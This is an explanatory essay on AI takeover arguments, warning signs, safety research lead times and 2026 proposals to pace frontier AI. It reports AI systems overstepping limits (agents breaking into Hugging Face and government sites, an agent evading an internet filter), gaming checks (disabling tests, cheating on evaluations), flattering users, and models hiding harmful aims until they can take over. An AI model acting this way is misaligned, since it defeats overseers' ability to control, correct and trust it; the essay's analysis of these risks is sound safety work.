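In 2022 Soares described a failure that can happen without deceit, which he called the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI system will at some point reason well enough to master fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its abilities would carry over to these fields further than its alignment would. Failed predictions can lead the system to correct a false belief about physics, but nothing in physics corrects an aim that differs from what its developers wanted. Soares compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children but also produced minds capable of inventing contraception.

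A better lie detector might catch a system that was preparing a treacherous turn, but it would not help before a sharp left turn, because the system could still be sincere at that point.

The evidence on whether alignment carries over to more capable models is mixed. OpenAI's long-running model got round a restriction where its predecessors had stopped and reported back, which looks like a small case of ability growing faster than alignment. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier points instead to Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was extremely rare. The MIRI researcher replies that other faults persist, such as chatbots that feed users' delusions and coding models that quietly disable tests.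 Developers seem to have carried some good behaviour over to much stronger models, though less than they wanted.

Soares's version also depends more on a jump than the before-and-after argument does, because he imagined one team's AI threatening the world more or less single-handedly. To do that, the AI would need a large lead over other AI systems.

### Whether the argument needs a jump

Collier thinks the book's argument needs a fast takeoff too, though she reports that Yudkowsky denies this. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one chance at aligning a superintelligence. Without some radical break, she finds it very hard to believe that disaster is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

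Part of the dispute concerns Sable, the book's fictional AI, whose makers leave it to think overnight for sixteen hours. In that time it works out an escape plan that will succeed. Collier calls this a sudden new ability. One defender of the book answers that earlier versions of Sable had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them, and that the technical advances behind Sable are no bigger than those between recent OpenAI models. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, makes the more practical objection that Sable's makers suddenly give it far more parallel computing power. Real engineers would probably increase the power in stages, though he doubts that doing so would have saved a careless company.

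In her reply to the MIRI researcher, Clara Collier withdraws her claim that the book's case needs an intelligence explosion. She accepts that the case may be plausible without a jump, but she can't see how it could be certain. She would have agreed if the book had claimed only an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies.

A threshold can therefore exist without any jump in ability. The fifth premise, that nothing developers learn on the way will be good enough, does require a jump or some other explanation. Without that premise, Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that the risk is far too high, but not that disaster is almost certain.

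### What systems just below the threshold can teach

Shlegeris accepts a claim close to the book's, that building a superintelligence with today's methods, in a world like today's, would probably be catastrophic. But he expects the world to be very different by the time anyone builds one. That might be decades away, powerful AI might have been in use for years, and researchers would have had much more practice with systems that do harmful things nobody intended. The book gives almost no reason to think these differences won't matter, and he thinks they give developers many chances to reduce the risk.

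*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes an exchange in which Shlegeris also pressed Yudkowsky on this. Yudkowsky had told a story about a dragon in which everything happens gradually. Shlegeris answered that the argument then depends on some crucial behaviour that researchers would never see in weaker systems, however hard they looked. Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction in the same discussion. He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from earlier failures.

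How much warning overseers get depends largely on whether AI systems become able to hide harmful aims before they become able to take over. If hiding is harder, overseers will see harmful aims in systems that are still too weak to take over. If hiding is easier, there will be a period when every system looks safe, whether it is or not. Suppose a system can hide its aims reliably at an ability of 100 and take over at 120, and ability grows by 10 points a year. Overseers will then see two years of clean results before a system can take over, or four years if ability grows half as fast.

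Systems just below 100 would be the most useful to study and the hardest to interpret. If a new training method stopped their visible misconduct, it might have removed the harmful aim or given them the last bit of skill they needed to hide it.

Evidence from today's models doesn't show which skill will come first. Models increasingly recognise tests, but METR repeatedly caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, so at least that model did not reliably hide its cheating.

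Researchers could learn more by developing a detection method on one generation of models, then trying it unchanged on the next. If it kept working over several generations, the fifth premise would look weaker. Yudkowsky could still object that none of those models had a real chance of taking over, as the fourth premise requires, but that difference might not stop the method from working. If the method had to be rebuilt for every generation, Shlegeris would have less reason to expect practice on weak systems to help with stronger ones.

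Time is also a problem. One commenter on his review compares the hope of automating alignment research to going from alchemy to a first-try moon landing in about three years. The commenter calls this only "moderately crazy", but still wants people to worry about it.

### Whether weaker systems would give themselves away

Some researchers expect misaligned systems to act too soon and get caught. A system may overestimate its chances. It may also have little to gain by waiting, since its developer will soon replace it with a model that has different aims. For the same reason, it has little to lose if the attempt fails. With c at 0.25 in the earlier formula, it acts at a 20% chance of success, and four out of five first attempts fail.

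A few misaligned systems that acted too early and failed would be enough to warn overseers. If 20 misaligned models came out one after another, and each had a 10% chance of acting early and failing, the chance of at least one warning would be 88%. That assumes their mistakes are independent, but models with similar training might all decide to wait. A model might also wait if it expected its successor to share its aims, or if it could pass them on through training data it wrote.

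Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, expects visible failures that grow in size long before AI could take over the world. OpenAI's record so far fits his prediction. In 2025 GPT-4o flattered its users, in July 2026 the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people discovered both failures. But neither case involved a system known to be waiting for a better opportunity, and overseers would have no record of a system that was still waiting undetected.

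The threshold argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, but speed affects whether developers get a warning. A failed takeover attempt can give warning only if some systems are strong enough to try but too weak to succeed. If AI passes through that range of capability in a few months, developers may release only one or two such systems, or none.

Overseers also have to act on the warnings. In the FOOM discussion, a commenter brings up the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster. Temperature falls smoothly, but a seal either holds or fails. The case also supports Barak's view that people will get many chances with AI and could still waste all of them, because earlier flights had returned with damaged seals and NASA had kept launching.

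If overseers repeatedly caught takeover attempts that had a real chance of success, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up much of the third premise, because developers would have tested their methods in conditions close to the real ones. If misconduct instead disappeared from tests but kept turning up in records of ordinary use, people who expect early warnings would have to accept that systems can learn to wait.

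### Whether there is one threshold

Perhaps no single AI system will ever be able to take over. In her reply, Clara Collier disputes that a certain level of intelligence is enough to do so. Making a biological weapon, for example, may require slow laboratory experiments, however clever the designer is. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI is better than human experts but can't defeat humanity alone. The outcome in that range depends on how people respond and on other AI systems.

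A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* goes further and rejects the second premise, because he expects no point at which a single failure becomes permanent. He compares AI to genetically engineered people who become a little more capable with each generation. They would eventually be able to seize power by force, but he thinks they would more likely gain it gradually through ordinary business and politics, and nobody could point to the person whose birth decided it. If AI gains control this way, no single release has to be perfect, because developers can find the faults in one system and correct them in the next.

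The usual answer is that systems can fail together. Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written their story with thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed. Collier asks why so many systems, or even all the copies of Sable, would stay loyal to one another throughout a takeover. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of building a system with harmful aims. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 0.2%. If the harmful aims always come from the same flaw in a shared training method, it is 30%. The finding that models' mistakes are becoming more similar makes independence harder to assume, although making the same mistakes on a test is very different from cooperating in a takeover.

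There could also be a threshold for AI systems as a group. Suppose developers know that their systems are somewhat misaligned, but each one still does profitable work and is too weak to take over by itself. Every company gains by deploying more of them, and each deployment adds only a little to the danger. At some point the systems could together become stronger than everyone trying to control them, and nobody would know in advance which deployment would cross that threshold. So overseers can't always rely on older AI systems to restrain a slightly stronger new one, because that works only if most of the older systems side with the overseers.

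### Losing control without a threshold

Jan Kulveit argued in 2022 that continuous progress would give developers intermediate systems to test. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he and his colleagues described a loss of control that such tests might never reveal. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose much of their leverage, even if no law changes and no AI system rebels.

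Suppose a pensions ministry lets AI write its letters, then check its payments, then decide its appeals. At every stage, an audit confirms that the AI makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. Ten years later, nobody at the ministry can work out a pension without it. The ministry still has the legal power to correct the system, but it can't realistically use that power because turning the system off would stop the payments. If each such change removed 5% of an institution's remaining ability to reverse course, the institution would have 36% left after 20 changes, even though no single change would look like the moment when people lost control.

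Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one part of society to spread to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and the media. A government that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, so governments have a reason not to restrict it even if their citizens object.

This account doesn't need the first two premises, because it could hold even if AI never became able to defeat humanity and a first fatal failure never happened. It also doesn't require any system to hide its aims. Some researchers who think developers can avoid large gaps between successive models therefore worry more about gradual disempowerment than about a takeover.

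Critics of Kulveit and colleagues object that truly helpful AI systems would warn people about what was happening, and people could then vote to take decisions back while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues would have to give up their central claim if institutions regularly took decisions back even when this put them at a real disadvantage. If people saw the problem and kept delegating anyway, the critics would have to explain why.

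Neither side has much direct evidence yet. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, so each line probably got less human attention, but the company might still be able to return to slower work. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it had a working older version to go back to. The pensions ministry would first have to hire and train people to do work that nobody there remembered how to do.

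## Research lead times when the gap opens gradually

Overseers can correct a failure quickly only if somebody already knows how to fix it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If no existing method works, they have to invent one first, which can take years. Work on superalignment can therefore be urgent even if AI never makes a sudden jump.

### How a warning can come too late

The lead time, L, is how far in advance a line of safety research must start to be ready when it is needed. The warning time, W, is the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous gap and the point where correction fails. If L is longer than W, researchers who wait for the sign will finish too late.

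Smooth growth gives some warning, but how much depends on how early the first clear sign of trouble appears. Suppose correction will fail once AI reaches a certain score on Epoch's index, and the sign comes 14 points before that. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, overseers get one year of warning. At double the pace, they get six months. The sign would have to come 35 points ahead to give two and a half years of warning at the recent pace. If GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167, had been the first model that nobody could correct, that much warning would have required a sign in a model scoring 132, only about six points above the original GPT-4.

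When the lead time L is longer than the warning time W, researchers have to start L − W before the first sign. With a lead time of two and a half years and one year of warning, they have to start 18 months before it. If the sign were ten years away, they could safely wait eight and a half years, so L > W doesn't prove that the work must start today. But nobody knows when the sign will come, and anyone who thinks it could easily come within 18 months has reason to want the work under way now.

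### What takes the time

Researchers first have to work out what the problem is. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far, or in what ways, a superintelligence would surpass human experts, so nobody can yet design a method to fit it.

A new field also needs people, and recruiting and training them takes years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone who starts a doctorate after the warning may graduate after correction has failed.

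Some experiments require the strongest models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that independent researchers often find such work difficult. An outsider with a good idea may therefore have to wait for access.

Then other people have to believe the result. When OpenAI set up its superalignment team, it counted convincing the machine-learning and safety community as part of solving the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Convincing them could be slow if experts can't agree on what the evidence proves.

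Finally, developers have to adopt the method, which may not be ready for use even when it works in the laboratory. Debate is eight years old, and no leading AI company is known to use it in production. Part of that delay may be reasonable, since debate doesn't yet help reliably and companies can still manage without it.

### Work that extra researchers cannot speed up

Soares (2022) argues in *A note about differential technological development* that adding thousands of people makes a late start matter less only for work that can be done in parallel. In serial work, each step depends on the one before, so the extra people have to wait too.

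Soares gives the example of a research programme that takes 1,000 person-years. People can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on these in parallel. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that nobody can finish sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, the programme has one year to spare. If something brings AGI forward by two years, the programme fails, even if somebody else does all the parallel work. Soares uses this example to argue against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work advances alignment even more. He thinks they usually gain parallel work and lose serial time, which is scarcer.

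Researchers can mostly study how current models behave in parallel, with each person watching a different model. Finding the right concepts depends more on steps that have to happen in order. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic ideas. Fields also sometimes grow up around slightly wrong ideas, which last until a new generation of researchers replaces them. If alignment has to replace its basic ideas three times in this way, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

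One reader objected that these examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Once somebody has worked out how to do it at all, large numbers of engineers could help with the rest. If the serial work comes first in this way, the lead time is

L = S + P/k

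Here S is the serial time in years, P is the parallel work in years at today's level of effort, and k is the factor by which extra people or AI speed up the parallel work. With two years of serial work, four years of parallel work and an eightfold speed-up, the lead time S + P/k is 2 + 4/8 = 2.5 years, so one year of warning would be 1.5 years too short.

| Assumption | Lead time | With one year of warning |
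|---|---|---|
| S = 2, P = 4, k = 8 | 2.5 years | 18 months late |
| No extra help (k = 1) | 6 years | 5 years late |
| Unlimited extra help | 2 years | 1 year late |
| Parallel work runs alongside the serial work | 2 years | 1 year late |
| Serial work takes only six months | 1 year | just in time |
| AI does the serial work four times as fast | 1 year | just in time |

A longer warning would also reverse the result. With three years of warning, researchers could wait for the first sign and still finish six months early.

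Adding more help soon stops making much difference. Going from an eightfold speed-up to a sixteenfold one saves three months, while halving the serial work saves a year. Funders also can't choose any speed-up they like. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw effort available or the means to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If researchers can only organise themselves well enough for a fourfold speed-up, the lead time in the example rises to three years.

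The formula also suggests doing serial work early. A year of serial work done before the warning shortens the lead time by a full year, while a year's worth of parallel work shortens it by about six and a half weeks, because eight times the effort after the warning would finish that work in six and a half weeks.

It isn't always obvious which work is serial, though. Suppose researchers have four ideas, each of which takes a year to test and has an independent 30% chance of working. Testing them one after another could take four years. If four teams test them at once, there is a 76% chance that at least one idea works within a year. Testing in parallel doesn't help if the second idea comes from studying why the first one failed. Another of Soares's readers adds that people may need the results of parallel work to learn which serial problem is worth years of their time.

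### What to do early and what to leave

Nobody has measured S, and estimates of how long serial work takes differ widely. Soares's illustration uses 25 years, while Ord notes in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that examples from business suggest a couple of years at most. Of his reasons for starting early, Ord is least certain about the need for serial work.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn afterwards that they worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

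Other work gains from an early start. Changing a field's direction helps more before the field has spent years going the wrong way. People and organisations that improve their skills early have longer to use them. An hour spent early on bringing people into the field might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord therefore recommended building the field and setting its direction first, and leaving most specific research until later. He allowed for some early research, partly to find out which problems are real and partly to make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

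When Ord made his case in 2014 for delaying the specific research, surveys of experts put even odds on roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so most of the danger seemed 25 to 35 years away. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If that is right, Ord's case for delay mostly no longer applies, and there is little time left for a new doctoral programme to produce useful results.

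But the date is uncertain, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this is a reason to do some specific research early. An extra year of work is worth more when little has been done, as will be the case if AI comes soon and only the people working now can help. If AI comes late, many others will have worked on its safety by then. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total effort, so an extra person-year raises that chance ten times as much when the total is 100 person-years as when it is 1,000.

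He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. So the value of extra work on the early problem, relative to the late one, was

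0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

In a second model, work done today is assumed to attract more work later, which favours work on more distant problems. In that model, work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

These figures are sensitive to the guesses behind them. In the first model, combining everyone's lowest guesses gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer. He concludes only that neither kind of work is hugely more valuable than the other and that people may have been neglecting early arrival. He counted the next two decades as soon, and eleven of those years have now passed.

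In *Broad Timelines*, Ord comes closer to this view. He gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He expects the uncertainty to last until only crude responses are possible, so he thinks waiting for certainty is a mistake. He still defends slow projects. He sees about a one-in-five chance of such AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value, compared with only 20% for someone who puts that chance at 80%. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has its own advantages, because it is more concrete and fewer people are doing it.

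### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, without waiting for a warning, OpenAI formed a superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that existing alignment methods would not work on it. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence in four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over that period. The team also planned to train misaligned models deliberately, to check that its methods would catch them.

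The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said it never received anything close to 20%, and OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still delivered most of the computing power too late for much of a four-year plan.

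The people Kahn spoke to were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members.

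A shortage like this can greatly lengthen a lead time. Suppose the four-year plan had two years of serial work and two years of parallel work at the promised level of computing power. If the team got a quarter of that power and the parallel work slowed in proportion, the parallel work would take eight years and the whole plan would take ten.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for a very tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on making future ones safe. In effect, Altman and Brockman were betting that testing each model would reveal problems early enough to fix them in the next. That is reasonable if most research lead times are short, but less than a year earlier OpenAI had announced a four-year programme because it thought the problem needed scientific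 breakthroughs.

Some of the work continued. The team had already published its study of weak-to-strong generalisation, and Leike took up the same problem at Anthropic, where automated researchers later made rapid progress on it.

It is unclear how much of the original goal survives at OpenAI. The company says it devotes much of its internal alignment research to methods that can keep pace with more capable models. It also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, partly to support foundational research in case today's methods don't scale. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which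 assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The four years end in July 2027. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 30 November 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This suggests they don't think the problem is nearly solved.

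### Objections to starting early

The nearsightedness Ord describes could defeat the argument for starting early. In the worked example, researchers need to do 18 months of serial work before the warning. That would take them 15 years if early work is only a tenth as useful because it studies the wrong systems, and three years if it is half as useful.

Some early work has lasted, though. Iterated amplification and debate are both older than GPT-3, and researchers were still testing debate on the strongest models of 2026. These are probably among the best cases, since people forget the ideas that led nowhere, but they suggest that general methods of supervision stay useful longer than fixes for one particular model.

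Kim and colleagues propose another way to start without knowing what the final system will look like. Developers would work through a series of models and increasingly hard tasks, for example from arithmetic to calculus to a famous theorem. At each stage they would make a model more capable, look for harmful behaviour under controlled conditions, train the model to behave safely, and decide how big the next step should be. The steps would be small at first, when errors in supervision are common, and larger later. Researchers would therefore encounter new dangers in models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

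This is still only a conceptual framework, and it assumes that developers have time to correct each model before they build the next. The paper's case for urgency is also incomplete. Kim and colleagues argue that if people wait until superintelligence exists, they may not understand the dangers, and the AI may control the systems they would use to intervene. That is a good reason not to wait for superintelligence, but the more common proposal is to wait for clear warnings from weaker systems. The paper gives no timetable, so it can't show that those warnings would come too late.

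Many people expect that AI will later do most of the research. One of Soares's readers describes an "alignment escape velocity", at which aligned AI helps researchers improve their methods fast enough to stay ahead of the next, more capable system. The reader expects at least a few years for this and adds that developers would probably have to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

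Besides adding researchers, AI that thinks faster than people could speed up serial work, which is why one row of the table ends just in time. But some serial work consists of waiting for long training runs or months-long trials to finish, or for sceptical experts to be convinced. Suppose one of the two serial years is thinking and the other is waiting. If AI makes only the thinking ten times as fast, the lead time is 0.1 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.6 years, which is still too long for one year of warning. The same AI may also speed up capability research. If it doubles the pace of progress, the warning shrinks to six months.

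Another objection is that present failures deserve the effort more. Chatbots already mislead people, and AI agents have broken into other companies' computers. Research on these failures can also help with later ones, especially if it finds better ways to check work that people can't easily judge. But present failures attract effort anyway because customers complain about them. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, an extra researcher may do more good working on later failures, which are more neglected, even if present ones are just as serious. OpenAI originally planned to work on both, with the superalignment team adding to the company's work on current models.

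The hardest objection to answer is that some research can't begin until the systems exist. A commenter on Soares's note gives an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits learn features that people can't understand, while larger networks trained on photographs learn features that people can mostly understand. Someone who had studied only the small networks might have given up on the approach.

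Researchers can sometimes use a substitute, such as a weaker model trained to deceive. Without a good enough substitute, they can do only some of the work early. Suppose one of the two serial years in the example requires a model strong enough to give the first clear warning. Even if researchers finish the other year's work in advance, they still need a year and a half after the warning but have only one year. AI progress would have to slow down enough to give them the other six months.

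## Slowing capability growth so that oversight can keep up

Developers decide how fast to improve their AI systems, so they partly control how fast the overseer gap opens. They can make each new model only slightly stronger than the last, wait before using it, or stop when something goes wrong. Leading companies did some of this in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Some of their leaders also called for limits that would apply to everyone.

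The earlier formula for the gap also gives a speed limit. Suppose an overseer can correct at most d points of growth in a correction cycle of length T, and the overseer's own ability to judge grows at a rate g_o. The gap then opens gradually as long as the system's growth rate, g_s, satisfies

g_s ≤ g_o + d/T

If d is 3 points on Epoch's index, the cycle takes six months and the overseer isn't improving, the limit is 6 points a year, less than half the recent pace of 14. A three-month cycle raises the limit to 12. If the overseer also improves by 4 points a year, the limit is 16, which is above the recent pace, so no slowdown is needed. But nobody knows d, so any real limit has to be based on something easier to observe.

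### What each kind of limit requires

| Limit | What somebody must measure | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller increases between training runs | How capable the next model will be, before anyone trains it | Each leading developer, though one can start alone |
| Thresholds that trigger safeguards | Particular dangerous abilities, soon after they appear | The developer, and someone with the power to refuse a release |
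| Pauses after failures | Whether a failure happened, and whether the fix works | The developer that failed, and others using similar methods |
| An agreed limit on the rate of progress | A score that means the same thing at every company | All leading developers, eventually including those in China |

Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount, so a fixed limit would still allow more capable models every year. Capability thresholds apply directly to dangerous abilities, but testers may not find such an ability until a company has used the model for months.

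A company can also rewrite its own threshold rules. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted that rule, none would have to pause in a close race.

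On 4 September 2026, New York legislators called on all leading AI companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they didn't see the framework as a substitute for laws.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

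Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

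OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, also attributes the decision to poor safety test results. By early December, Zvi Mowshowitz was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Withholding GPT-6.1 therefore delayed OpenAI's next flagship by about two months at most.

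These pauses gave engineers time to repair particular faults, but they barely changed the overall pace. The index rises 14 points a year, so stopping all progress for two weeks would hold it back by about half a point, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training in August. Each pause also followed a failure that somebody had noticed, so pauses of this kind do nothing about failures that overseers miss.

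### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow down before the next failure. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

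Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly. He compares studying alignment on them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with embedded evaluators at each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

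Anthropic described this appeal more cautiously in the share prospectus it filed that autumn. Mowshowitz quotes the company as writing that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines."

On 30 November, after Anthropic had gone public, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them as follows:

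- companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies;
- a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

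Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and that Amodei said it could get longer over time.

The waiting period acts directly on the feedback loop, because a model can't speed up research that it isn't allowed to do. But the company can carry on with its older model in the meantime. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, waiting W days costs the company only

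delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

With s at 2, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait by 45. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, an assumption he considers optimistic. Over six generations, with s at 2, the 14-day wait delays research by six weeks in total. The proposed legal version delays it by six to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

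Even a short wait could stop a flawed model from helping to build the next one, provided overseers find the flaw in time. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which fits within a two-week wait. The six to eleven weeks in the Medicare case would require the longer wait.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

An agreed limit needs a common measure. Jakub Pachocki's measure of how well models predict unseen text, which he proposed on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, could serve as one. It is called perplexity. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, then

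log-perplexity = −(average of ln p over all the tokens)

A lower number means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to this number, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code. Assuming OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, the last column converts them into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the right token.

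| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't pass until they can monitor AI better, for example with a replacement for today's monitoring of written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he didn't name a first limit or a date.

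A perplexity limit applies however a company makes its progress. Amodei attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI doing AI research, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes its own progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. If OpenAI is right, a waiting period on new models would have slowed that progress only a little, while a perplexity limit could still have stopped it.

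Perplexity has serious faults as a basis for a limit, and Pachocki lists several himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. It doesn't measure any gains made after pretraining, so a company could stop at the agreed score and keep making its models more capable.

The scores are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models both give the word "pension" a probability of 25%. The model that treats it as one token has a log-perplexity of 1.39 on that word, while the model that splits it into two averages 0.69 per token, though it predicted the word no better. Developers can fix this by measuring per byte of text. Microsoft, which uses the same tokens and test set as OpenAI, has already reported a score of 0.819 that can be compared with OpenAI's.

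Some of any text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose it is 0.60. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remains. Evenly spaced limits would then allow larger jumps in ability as models approached the minimum.

### Barak's danger threshold

Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in charge with the help of monitoring and aligned AI systems, according to Mowshowitz's post on whether people should hand control to AI. He argues that if aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones, people can use that advantage to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. He thinks developers are not on course to achieve this. It would take a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

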